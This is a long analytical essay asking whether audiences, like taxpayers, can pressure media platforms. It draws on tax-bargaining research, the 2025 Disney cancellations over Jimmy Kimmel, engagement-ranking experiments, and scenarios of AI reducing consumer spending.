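Audiences could withdraw collectively in place of creators, and they would have more to withhold than Reddit's moderators did, because the platform would lose its revenue if they all left. But they would have to organise without the moderators' ability to close a forum to everyone, and without the shared workplace and union that helped the screenwriters stay on strike for 148 days.

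## Does paying with attention or a subscription give audiences the leverage of taxpayers?

A platform would lose its revenue if its whole audience left, much as a government without oil revenue would if nobody paid tax. Many political scientists think rulers first shared power because they needed taxpayers' money, which suggests that audiences might gain similar power over platforms. But people give platforms only a little at a time, such as an evening's attention or a monthly fee, and this may not give them the same power.

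### Bargaining over taxes

Bates and Lien (1985) argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that a government that wants revenue may do well to bargain with the people it taxes, adopting policies they prefer so that they pay more willingly. People get better terms if they can move their assets out of the tax collector's reach.

Suppose a king taxes a merchant's wool, worth 1,000, at 10 per cent. He is fighting a war that is worth 30 to him but disrupts her trade. If she would respond by sending 400 worth of wool through foreign ports, the war would cost him 40 in tax, and he should end it. If she could move only 200 worth, it would cost him 20, and he would go on fighting. A farmer who hated the war just as much would have no influence, because he can't move his fields.

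Such bargains needn't benefit everyone. In the working-paper version of their article, Bates and Lien say a government's need for revenue can let particular groups gain control over policy. They think this helps explain the limitations of democracy as well as its origins.

A ruler could also take the money by force, but force is expensive. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that rulers raise as much revenue as their bargaining power and the costs of collecting it allow. She calls it "quasi-voluntary compliance" when people choose to pay taxes because they expect the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and others to pay too, although he can still punish anyone who refuses. Collecting taxes from willing people is much cheaper than forcing unwilling ones to pay, so a ruler has a reason to make concessions to willing taxpayers.

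The people who bargain may want revenue as much as a king does. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on taxation in classical Athens, argues that implicit bargaining between politicians and the poor majority led the city to maximise its revenue.

This kind of bargaining protects ordinary people only if they notice that they are paying and can stop. They must also be able to stop together, because few of them pay enough to matter alone. And the ruler must lose more by ignoring them than by giving in.

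### Does paying tax make people demand more?

Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, tested two versions of the theory with data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. In the first, people resent taxes as such, so heavier taxes should push a government towards democracy. In the second, people compare what they pay with what they get, so taxes matter only relative to government spending. The data supported only the second.

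Ross calls the ratio of taxes to spending the "price" of government services. If two governments each collect 20 from a citizen, but one also has oil money and spends 40 on him while the other spends 20, the first charges half the price and should face less pressure. A platform that used cheap AI to offer a lot of entertainment for few advertisements might likewise face less pressure from its audience.

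Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of taxes from that of the countries' other differences. Haber and Menaldo (2011), cited in Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), followed countries over long periods and concluded that natural resources do not cause authoritarian rule. Three experiments avoid part of the problem by taxing some people and not others.

Paler's experiment took place in Blora, an Indonesian district that gets most of its revenue from the central government and was expecting a windfall from oil and gas. Her team visited 1,863 adults in 93 villages. Some earned 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, for taking part. Others earned 14,000 and handed 4,000 back as a simulated tax, so both groups kept the same amount. The team then showed the first group how much of the district's budget came from windfalls and the second how much came from taxes.

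The tax group was 5 percentage points more willing to monitor the budget. It was also 6 points more likely to send a postcard asking the district government to do a better job, which meant walking about ten minutes to a postbox. People could instead send a postcard saying they were satisfied. The tax made people more critical, but it did not increase the total number of postcards.

Half of the participants also learned that only about 30 per cent of the budget went on programmes and services for citizens. This raised by 44 points the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed. People who had paid no tax reacted as strongly as taxpayers. Information about waste can therefore provoke people whether or not they have paid, so the theory matters less than it first appears to.

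In 2022, a team reran Paler's analysis with her data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims, four of them only approximately, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies. The team checked the calculations but did not run a new experiment in another place.

Lucy Martin used games in Uganda in which a "citizen" could pay to punish a "leader" for how the leader had divided a group's money. Each pair played only once, so the citizen could not expect better treatment later. Taxing citizens made them 12 per cent more willing to punish, or 30 per cent among those with the most experience of paying tax. *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*, a summary by IPA, which carried out the study, reports an average of 13 per cent and a sample of 371 Kampala residents.

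Martin's explanation is loss aversion, meaning that people mind losing money they have earned more than missing out on the same amount. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues later found that people in Uganda and Ghana demand more of leaders when they feel that public money is their own. *Accountability and taxation* connects the two explanations: if people think of public money as theirs, they may feel its misuse as a loss.

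The largest of the three experiments used a real tax. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel (2020) studied 356 neighbourhoods of a Congolese city, some of which were randomly chosen for a property-tax campaign. For most residents it was the first time the state had asked them to pay a formal tax. About 11.6 per cent paid in the neighbourhoods with a campaign, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Residents of the campaign neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Taking part cost the average citizen the equivalent of a day's household income.

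If only the people who paid had changed their behaviour, more than two in five of them would have had to start taking part. More likely, the request for money also affected people who never paid. But the new participants may not have represented everyone the government taxed. ICTD, a research centre on taxation and development, notes that 75 per cent of those at the meetings were men.

These experiments are good evidence that taxing people leads at least some of them to demand more. They are much weaker evidence that rulers then concede, because they mainly measured what citizens did. Ross studied how governments changed, but without an experiment's control over causes. The effect on citizens is also modest, so an audience that felt just as taxpayers do would still need a way to turn its displeasure into a loss for the platform.

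### How audiences pay

| What bargaining requires | Tax | Subscription | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice the payment | Usually with a direct tax, less with a tax hidden in prices | Yes, especially when the price rises | They notice advertisements but rarely add up the time |
| They can withhold it | Only by moving, avoiding the tax or risking punishment | Yes, by cancelling | Yes, but habit brings many of them back |
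| They can act together | Through parties, assemblies or revolts | A campaign can ask everyone to cancel at once | There is no single payment to refuse |
| Ignoring them is costly | If the state has little other income | If enough cancel and stay away | If hours fall by more than revenue per hour rises |

Subscribers come closest to meeting all four conditions. They see a price and have to approve it at least once, although many forget about subscriptions that renew automatically. They can also cancel in a few minutes.

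Attention is more like a tax hidden in the price of soap or petrol. In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues found that countries that rely on these indirect taxes have less accountable governments than those that rely on direct ones. In experiments in Uganda, people who paid a hidden indirect tax felt little ownership of the budget and were less willing to punish leaders who gave them little. Many Ugandans were unaware of even very common indirect taxes.

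The parallel with indirect taxes isn't perfect, because advertisements are hard to miss. But people may see them as an annoyance rather than a payment, and so feel no ownership of the revenue. The evidence on indirect taxes is also mixed, and a new one can make people very aware of what they pay. A service that starts showing advertisements after years without them may likewise provoke more anger than one that has always had them. An ad-free subscription may have a similar effect, since it puts a price on the attention viewers were giving away.

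A platform learns much more about what people want from their attention than from their subscriptions. Someone who skips a machine-made song objects to that song, whereas someone who cancels a music subscription might object to the songs, the price or the chief executive. Audiences can therefore influence which works a platform shows more effectively through their daily choices, though cancelling is a better way to punish a decision that affects the whole service. The platform can misread both, since a viewer may keep watching something she wishes she had never started, and a subscriber may cancel for reasons unrelated to the policy that campaigners want to change.

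Paying by subscription and paying with attention also give people different weight. Under a flat subscription, someone who watches for one hour a month brings in as much as someone who watches for a hundred. On a platform funded by advertising, the second person brings in far more, or perhaps less if advertisers don't want to reach him.

### A fifth more advertisements

Suppose an audience watches for 100 hours and the platform shows 10 advertisements an hour, each earning 1. Revenue is 100 × 10 = 1,000. The platform considers raising its ad load, the number of advertisements it shows per hour, from 10 to 12.

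If hours fall by 5 per cent, revenue rises to 95 × 12 = 1,140. If they fall by 20 per cent, revenue drops to 80 × 12 = 960. Only the second audience restrains the platform, though the first may dislike the extra advertisements just as much. The change increases revenue as long as hours fall by less than about 16.7 per cent.

Suppose the platform has one audience of each kind. If it can set a different load for each, it will choose 12 for the first and 10 for the second, for a total of 2,140. The people most likely to leave get better treatment, like the merchant with wool to ship abroad, but that does not help those who stay. If the platform must use one load for both audiences, it will still choose 12, because it gains 140 from the first and loses only 40 from the second. It would keep the load at 10 only if the second audience were more than three and a half times as large as the first.

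Subscription services can make the same distinction by offering a discount to anyone who starts to cancel. A subscriber who accepts pays less, but the service keeps the policy that annoyed him and charges everyone else the same as before.

Habit can also hide how much people mind advertisements. In 2018 Huang, Reiley and Riabov published an experiment on Pandora, an American music service, which varied the ad load for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to advertisements as a one-month test would have suggested. If the first audience's 5 per cent fall in the example grew to 15 per cent in the same way, revenue at the higher load would still be 1,020, so the platform would still gain. Heavier ad loads at Pandora also led more people to buy its ad-free subscription, so some of the listeners who left to avoid advertisements still paid the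 company.

Research on taxes has a similar gap. In *Do Visible Taxes Cause Protest?*, Isaac Martin and Gabay observe that economists have studied how taxes change what people buy, invest and earn, but have rarely asked when people respond by demanding a different policy. Likewise, a platform that tests showing more ads can measure how many viewing hours it loses but miss the anger of people who keep watching. That anger may not hurt the platform until somebody gives those viewers a reason to leave together.

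### Jimmy Kimmel and Disney's subscribers

On 17 September 2025 the American television network ABC suspended Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show over remarks he made after the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Earlier that day the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, had threatened action against ABC and its stations. Nexstar, which owns many local stations that carry ABC's programmes and needed the commission's approval for a merger, had also said it would stop showing Kimmel. Critics of the suspension urged people to cancel Disney+ and Hulu, the streaming services of ABC's owner, Disney. On 22 September Disney announced that Kimmel would return the next day.

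Antenna, a firm that tracks subscriptions, estimated that Americans cancelled about 3 million Disney+ subscriptions and 4.1 million Hulu subscriptions that month. The share of subscribers who cancelled had doubled since August, from 4 to 8 per cent at Disney+ and from 5 to 10 per cent at Hulu. At August's rates, there would have been roughly 3.5 million fewer cancellations. The number of households that cancelled was smaller than the number of cancellations, because many subscribe to both services.

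Some of those people may have cancelled because of the price. On 23 September Disney announced price rises for the following month, including an extra $2 a month for Disney+ with advertisements. Antenna's figures cover all of September and don't record why people cancelled, so 3.5 million is closer to an upper limit on the number who cancelled in protest than a count of them. However, it would exclude people who intended to cancel but hadn't done so by the end of the month.

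The company's worldwide totals show no sign of mass cancellations. Disney+ ended the quarter on 27 September with about 132 million subscriptions, nearly 4 million more than three months earlier, and Hulu grew by more than 8 million, largely through a deal with a cable company. These totals include people who signed up before the suspension and people who get the services through a cable package, and may include some who had cancelled but had paid until the end of the month.

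If each of the 3.5 million extra cancellations cost Disney $10 a month and nobody came back, it would lose about $420 million in revenue a year. That is less than 0.5 per cent of its annual revenue of about $94 billion. But its streaming business made an operating profit of only about $1.3 billion that year. Losing a subscriber saves a streaming service very little, so most of the $420 million would come out of that profit, cutting it by nearly a third. Many people probably did come back, since Kimmel was off the air for less than a week.

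People other than subscribers also put pressure on Disney. Hollywood unions protested, and more than 400 actors and other artists signed an open letter defending free speech. A co-creator of one of ABC's best-known dramas said he would not work for the company unless it lifted the suspension. Even some Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, criticised the commission's chairman. But the commission's threat remained, and Nexstar and Sinclair, another large station owner, kept the show off their stations until 26 September.

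Disney said it decided to bring Kimmel back after conversations with him. It decided within five days, when it could see how many subscribers were cancelling but outsiders could not. The cancellations are strong evidence that subscribers can act in large numbers at short notice, and they gave Disney a financial reason to bring him back. There is no good way to tell whether Disney would have done so without the cancellations, because performers were pressing for his return at the same time as subscribers.

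Having a subscription to cancel helped the protesters. Kimmel's show was on a broadcast network and already off the air, so his viewers could hardly threaten to stop watching it. Instead, they cancelled subscriptions sold by the network's owner. People who watched only free television could have boycotted ABC's other programmes, but the effect would have been less visible than a doubling in cancellations.

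These subscribers were also acting on behalf of a human performer. They knew his name and face, and could tell when he was gone and when he came back. Other performers with large followings told them what to do. If Disney had owned an AI-generated host and altered its jokes after a government threat, it would not have had to suspend anyone, and the audience might never have noticed. There would also have been no colleagues to refuse work. A platform that replaces its creators could therefore weaken its audience's power too, even if all its revenue still came from that audience.

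### Taxpayers had assemblies

In the usual account, taxpayers eventually gained lasting influence as well as occasional concessions. Ross describes how monarchs in early modern Europe gave up some authority to parliaments in exchange for being able to raise new taxes. A parliament kept meeting after the king had his money, so it could attach conditions to the next payment and check whether he had kept his promises.

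Boucoyannis (2013) disputes this account in *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation*. She argues that Americans gained representation by overthrowing the British government and then building on an existing institution, not by making their taxes conditional on it. If she is right, taxpayers can't count on an assembly just because a ruler needs their money. Audiences would have even less reason to expect one, since a platform can fund itself without asking them to approve a budget.

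A cancellation campaign doesn't give subscribers a recurring forum for making demands, as parliament gives taxpayers. Disney's subscribers got one programme back, but they gained no say over whom the company would suspend next or what its services recommended. Disney went ahead with its price rise in October. Subscribers supply much of the company's money but, unlike shareholders, have no vote at its annual meetings.

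A company might serve its audience well without giving it a vote. Levi (2019) distinguishes between a government's providing goods and services reliably and its holding power legitimately. She writes that a government's trustworthiness is at best necessary, but not sufficient, for people to think it legitimate. Viewers could similarly like what a platform shows them and still object to its deciding alone what everyone else sees.

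Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice and voting among the ways people deliberately control large institutions. They expect AI to weaken boycotts and other consumer pressure by leaving people with a smaller share of the economy's resources. A person who lost most of her income would still have a vote that counted as much as anyone's, but she would have fewer subscriptions to cancel, and advertisers would pay less to reach her.

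From 2009, Facebook users could vote on some changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if at least 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012 the company proposed several changes, including an end to the voting system. About 670,000 people voted, and some 88 per cent opposed the changes. But Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required roughly 300 million votes, and the company went ahead with the changes.

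## Does a platform that depends on attention serve its audience's interests?

A platform that depends on attention has to follow closely what its audience watches and skips. However, people often watch things they didn't plan to and later regret it. A platform can therefore respond to everything its audience does and still not give people what they want.

### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

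*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it because she seems to like them. She may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been fine.

Their model gives each user two selves. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app and judges what the visit was worth. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item before the deliberate self can decide whether to stop. The average visit then works out as follows:

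number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Here *v* is the average value of an item while the deliberate self is still interested, and *W* is the value the user could have got by spending that time on something else. *q* is the chance that the deliberate self wants more after each item, and *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The first part of each formula covers the time before the deliberate self has had enough, and the second part covers the time after, when each further item gives the user nothing and takes time worth *W* to her.

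Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on the impulsive self | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Some pull | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| The most pull she will put up with | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more than that | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| No pull, but interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

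A visit of 15 items is worth 7.5 to the user if the content stayed interesting for longer, and nothing if it was only harder to put down. A platform that measures the length of visits would see the same improvement in both cases. If it kept making the content harder to put down, visits would get longer until the user suddenly quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy but mistakenly treats longer visits as a sign of happier users. A company that earns money from every extra item users view has less reason to look for this mistake.

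Some pull may be good for people, since content that is hard to put down is often also more enjoyable. If *v* rises by 0.4 × *p* in this example, the user's benefit reaches its maximum of 6 when she sees 11 items. A platform that maximised the length of visits would get her to see about 18.6 items, and her benefit would again be zero.

In the model, a platform's dependence on people protects them because the deliberate self can refuse to open the app. A visit therefore has to be at least as good as the alternative, but it needn't be any better. This minimum assumes that people know how hard they will find it to stop. In the example where *v* stays at 1.5, a user who believed *p* was 0.5 when it was really 0.9 would expect to gain 4 but would lose 4.

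### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Twitter, now X, was a good place to test whether people want what they engage with, because it had two feeds. One ranked posts by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. The other showed the latest posts from accounts the user followed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

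In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten posts from each feed for 806 American users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users then rated the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

Overall, Twitter users rated posts from the engagement feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the feed of latest posts. If ratings followed a bell curve, a post from the engagement feed would be rated higher about 52 times in 100. For political posts, users preferred the feed of latest posts by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement feed's posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents.

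Milli and colleagues also built each user a third feed from the ten posts they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but most of the improvement came from leaving out posts by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Giving people the posts they ask for may therefore mean they hear less from those they disagree with.

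That third feed was drawn from only about 20 posts, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. With millions of posts available, users might have chosen some civil ones from their opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Paying for a platform to disappear

Someone can use a platform deliberately and still wish that it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked how much a student would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first if everyone else kept using it, and then if the researchers were also asking the other participants at the same university to stop. Finally, they asked what the student would pay, or need to be paid, for all the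 participants to stop together. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because their answers could determine whether they had to deactivate their accounts and how much they were paid.

| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to stop while others carry on | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to stop when others have been asked to stop too | $39 | $37 |
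| Amount they would pay for everyone to stop, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

Taken at face value, the averages mean that a TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used it. Quitting alone would cost her another $55, leaving her $79 worse off than if nobody used it, so she keeps using it.

In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that 40 per cent of TikTok users and 76 per cent of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. They found no such trap for map apps, which people also use heavily. Only 5 per cent would prefer a world without map apps, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies doesn't explain the result.

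The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The measure based on money implies that 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would be better off if everyone stopped using the platform. But when the researchers asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 per cent said yes for TikTok and 57 per cent for Instagram, so the two measures rank the platforms differently. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to get away from social media. Students also thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45 per cent chance of happening, though those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

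People can be caught in this trap without being impulsive. A daily time limit might help someone who can't stop scrolling, but someone who is afraid of being left out needs her friends to leave with her. The trap also gives companies a bad incentive, since a platform can keep users by making it more unpleasant to be off the platform as well as by improving its service. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple, whose phones show messages from Android phones in green, which makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone.

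A platform filled by AI might be a weaker trap of this kind. If everyone sees different machine-made videos, friends have less to talk about, and someone who stays away misses less. But a company could preserve the trap by giving everyone the same AI-generated series, or by keeping the messages and group chats that make people afraid to leave.

People who leave a platform for a while tend to report that they are better off. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues compared people who turned off Facebook for a month with others who kept it. Cal Newport's *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* quotes their findings that leaving freed an hour a day for the average person, slightly improved happiness and life satisfaction, and slightly reduced depression and anxiety. The improvement was 25 to 40 per cent of what people typically get from therapy. But those who left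 also paid less attention to the news and knew less about it, according to Digital Wellbeing's *four things that happen when you turn facebook off for a month*, so Facebook had also been useful to them.

### When less viewing pays

Companies have a commercial reason to care whether people regret their visits, because those who do may stop coming. YouTube acted on this when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on what companies have learned from their experiments, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than among users whose rankings YouTube had not changed.

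Facebook had a similar experience when it stopped sending users irrelevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first, but a year later they were spending more time there than a comparison group. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that clicks fell in the short term but more people kept coming back.

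The two-selves model helps explain these results. The impulsive self can prolong a visit, but the deliberate self decides whether to return, so return visits are a better guide to what people want than the length of a visit.

Return visits take time to measure. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily visitors. If half of the remaining effect appears each month, a two-week test would show about 28 per cent of the total and a three-month test about 88 per cent. A company that judged YouTube's change after three weeks would probably have reversed it.

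These are the best cases for the view that dependence on an audience makes a platform serve it. But the companies chose which experiments to talk about, and all three ended with people using the platform more or returning more often. By that measure, a student who returns to Instagram every day for fear of missing out would also count as a success. The cases show that a company will give up some viewing now to get more later, but not that it would accept a permanent loss of viewing to make people better off.

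Platforms ask people what they think through surveys and buttons for rejecting a recommendation. However, Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely have such answers, so rankings still rely mostly on engagement.

### Changing the ranking from outside

Researchers have recently begun to change people's feeds without the platforms' help. The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 American users saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Some people kept their normal feeds. The others got one of five new rankings, which used AI to find news from reliable sources, constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that went against political stereotypes.

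| Average effect of the five rankings | Change |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings towards own party and the other party, on a 100-point scale | 1.5 points smaller |
| Time on Facebook | 22 seconds a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 12 seconds a day less |
| Time on X | 19 seconds a day more |
| Quality of users' recent experiences on the platforms | 0.038 standard deviations worse |

The effect on party feelings is small, but hostility between the American parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so a 1.5-point reduction would undo two and a half years of growth. The effects on viewing time are also small, and on X viewing time increased. X had apparently not found the ranking that would keep people there longest, so a company that wants attention may not have tried the alternatives.

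Users, however, had slightly worse experiences with the new rankings. The decline came mainly from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, perhaps because bad news is depressing and people dislike seeing their assumptions contradicted. A ranking that moved constructive posts up and insulting or outraged ones down reduced hostility by more than the new rankings did on average, with no statistically significant decline in users' experiences. So a feed can be better for public life and no worse for its users, but a platform won't always get such a feed by satisfying users.

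The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people mostly use social media on their phones, so changing every feed might have larger effects. But of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, Stray and colleagues could include only the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey.

### If the platform has shaped what people want

The evidence so far uses people's considered opinion as the best available measure of a platform. But if culture shapes people's preferences, as Sahoo and Kulveit and colleagues argue, that opinion isn't independent of culture. People may never feel a cultural change as a loss, because it also changes what they would have missed.

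Suppose a girl grows up with AI-generated songs that last 40 seconds and finds anything longer unbearable. Her impulsive self and her deliberate self both want short songs, so nothing is wrong according to the two-selves model. She would say she was satisfied, keep her subscription, and not regret her evenings. Whether she has lost anything depends on how her life compares with one in which she could enjoy longer songs, and she can't make that comparison.

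The strongest form of the argument can't be tested by asking people whether they are satisfied. It predicts that they will be, and if they aren't, a defender can say that the process isn't finished. But the argument depends on the narrower claim that exposure to a platform changes what people want, and researchers can test that.

There is some evidence that using a platform can affect how much people want it. Digital Wellbeing reports that after a month without Facebook, people in Allcott's experiment valued it less and went on using it less. Using Facebook may have kept up a habit, or the break may have taught people that they could do without it. Either way, their opinion of Facebook before the break was a poor guide to their opinion afterward. This doesn't show that Facebook had changed their deeper values.

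Experiments that look for changes in political attitudes have found small effects or none. Stray and colleagues report 1.5 points in their own study and cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues (2025) that narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points by moving hostile political posts down in people's Twitter feeds for ten days. In a 2026 study of X, Gauthier and colleagues switched people between the ranked feed and the chronological one, which affected some political opinions but not hostility between the parties. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run with their owner, Meta, found no effect on polarisation.

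Sahoo writes that recommendation systems have already radicalised political debate and shifted elections. These experiments don't support such a strong claim, and the works Sahoo cites for it date from 2014. Evidence has also gone against a popular theory that YouTube led people step by step to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found people often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

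Still, such experiments could easily miss what Sahoo is worried about. They compare groups within the same culture, who have the same friends, hear the same songs in shops and see posts by creators who have already learned what the usual ranking rewards. If a platform had changed everybody's tastes, both groups would have changed and the experiment would find no difference. A better test would change the feeds of whole schools or towns, leave others alone and follow both for years.

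Even when a platform changes what people want, the change isn't necessarily harmful. Teachers spend years trying to get children to like books they wouldn't have picked for themselves. To judge whether a change is harmful, we need a standard that the platform didn't create.

One possibility is to use what people said they valued before the change. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a Twitter feed that ranks posts by each user's answers to a values survey. If a platform kept the answers, users could later compare their feeds with what they had asked for. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and few adults would want a feed that enforced what they believed at 15. Asking people again after a long break from the platform would at least show whether their approval depended on continued use.

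Sahoo proposes an index that would combine the share of attention that goes to human-made work, the share of content-selection decisions that people oversee, the share of social time spent with people rather than AI, and the variety of AI-generated culture compared with human culture. The index doesn't rely on satisfaction. It would help detect a loss of human influence, but it wouldn't show that people's wants had got worse, since a community could choose to give up some influence and be glad it did. Sahoo admits the proposal has no clean answer to that case.

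The students in Bursztyn's study are some evidence against the strongest form of the argument. They use Instagram a great deal, many of them since childhood, yet 57 per cent of the users among them said they would prefer a world without it. Heavy use hasn't stopped them from disapproving, but they have no way to leave together. They might not, however, notice a gradual narrowing of their taste as easily as they notice wasted hours.

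### Content made for one person

Recommendation systems have had to choose from works that already exist. With generative AI, a platform could make a new work for each person and keep adjusting it. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a host who can engineer potato chips with great precision, and write that choosing from a vast amount of content already comes close to that kind of engineering.

Their model can illustrate what tailoring might do. Suppose that the user in the earlier example, for whom *v* was 1.5, shares a feed with another user for whom *v* is 1.2. The second user will quit if *p* rises above two-thirds. If the platform must show both the same content, it does best to set *p* at two-thirds. Each then sees 12 items, and the first user still gains 3 from her visit, but only because the platform is keeping *p* low enough to retain the second. If the platform can tailor the content,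 it raises *p* to 0.833 for the first user alone. She then sees 15 items, the total rises from 24 to 27, and neither user gains anything from visiting.

This is an illustration and doesn't show how strongly AI-generated content can attract real people. The nearest measurements come from the experiment by Stray and colleagues, in which AI sorted existing posts and, in one version, matched news stories to each person's interests. These changes affected viewing time by less than half a minute a day. Writing a new post for each person might have a much larger effect than reordering existing ones, or it might not, since the platforms already had a vast number of posts to choose from.

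Sahoo's point that AI can produce and test variants much faster than people can adapt to them is true only of tests that give quick results. A platform could generate a thousand versions of a song in an afternoon and learn by evening which ones people played to the end, but it would have to wait to see which ones brought them back the next month. Faster production therefore gives the impulsive self more influence, unless the company waits for the slower results or finds a quick way to predict them.

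Some quick signals do seem to predict whether people return. At the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, people who work on ranking systems said that actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment, saving an item or following its maker, matter more for retention than a like. A company would probably serve people better by training its AI to produce work they save and come back to than by training it to keep them from closing the app. But it would have a financial reason to do so only if those people also brought in more money.

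## Could platforms stop needing human audiences too?

A platform has a financial reason to please its audience only while that audience brings in money. That could change in four ways. People could lose the income that makes them worth advertising to. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online for a person or a company, could watch and buy in people's place. Software could imitate an audience. Or a platform could get its money from other sources, such as fees from AI companies or its owner's profits from another business. In each case, the test is the same as the earlier one for oil income, which is whether the money would keep coming if the people left.

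### An audience with less to spend

Advertisers pay to reach people who might buy something. A shoe company gains very little from a viewer who can't afford shoes, however many hours he watches. Most people get their spending money from work, so if AI pushed wages down, the spending that a platform's ad revenue depends on could shrink even as people watched more.

Suppose a platform earns 100 from 1,000 viewers, half of it from the richest 100. The other 900 then lose their jobs to AI. They spend 60 per cent less and, with more free time, watch twice as much. If advertisers cut what they pay in line with spending, revenue from the 900 falls from 50 to 20, and total revenue falls to 70. The platform now earns a fifth as much from each hour the 900 watch.

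The loss also changes which viewers are more expensive to drive away. Suppose the managers must choose between a policy that would drive away a tenth of the richest viewers and one that would drive away a fifth of everyone else. Before the layoffs, the first policy would cost 5 and the second 10, so they choose the first. After the layoffs, the second costs only 4, so they choose it and lose 180 viewers instead of 10. The platform still depends entirely on its audience as a whole, but most viewers have much less money to withhold.

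Something similar happened to a British newspaper long before AI. The media historian James Curran has written about the *Daily Herald*, a left-wing paper with mostly working-class readers, which closed in 1964. In its last year it had about 4.7 million readers, nearly twice as many as *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* combined. It accounted for 8.1 per cent of national daily circulation but received only 3.5 per cent of the advertising revenue, so it earned about 43 per cent as much from advertising per copy as the average for national dailies.

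Curran blames the paper's closure largely on this lack of advertising. Its sales had also been falling for years, and it might have attracted more advertisers if it had had more young readers. But *The Times* survived with far fewer readers, because advertisers would pay much more to reach them. The money the *Herald*'s readers paid for their paper every day wasn't enough to keep it open.

Spending in the United States may already be as unequal as in the example. Early in 2025 the research firm Moody's Analytics estimated that the top tenth of earners accounted for nearly half of all consumer spending, up from about 36 per cent three decades earlier. Official surveys of household spending suggest a much lower share, so the exact figure is doubtful.

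Some advertisers also want something other than a sale. Political parties pay to reach voters, and people who lose their jobs can still vote, so their attention would keep some of its value, though mostly before elections.

### Production without consumers

Drago and Laine take the loss of spending power much further in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect that companies will briefly still depend on laid-off workers as customers, but that most consumer businesses would then fade away. Land, energy, computing power and robots would keep their value because they help powerful organisations do what they want. Owners might use them to settle Mars, mine the oceans or live in luxury. In the extreme case, they write, much of the economy "could run in loops that avoid human consumers entirely".

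One objection is that companies need customers. But a company that replaces its workers saves all of their wages and loses only a small part of their spending, since they mostly shopped elsewhere. Each company therefore has a reason to replace its workers, even if together they ruin their own market.

That would be a disaster for shops, but production as a whole could continue. The money a company makes from sales becomes somebody's income. If wages disappeared and profits grew, that income would go to owners, who could buy rockets rather than groceries. A mine could sell metal to a robot factory that sold robots to the mine. The scenario is consistent as accounting, but Drago and Laine don't estimate how likely it is.

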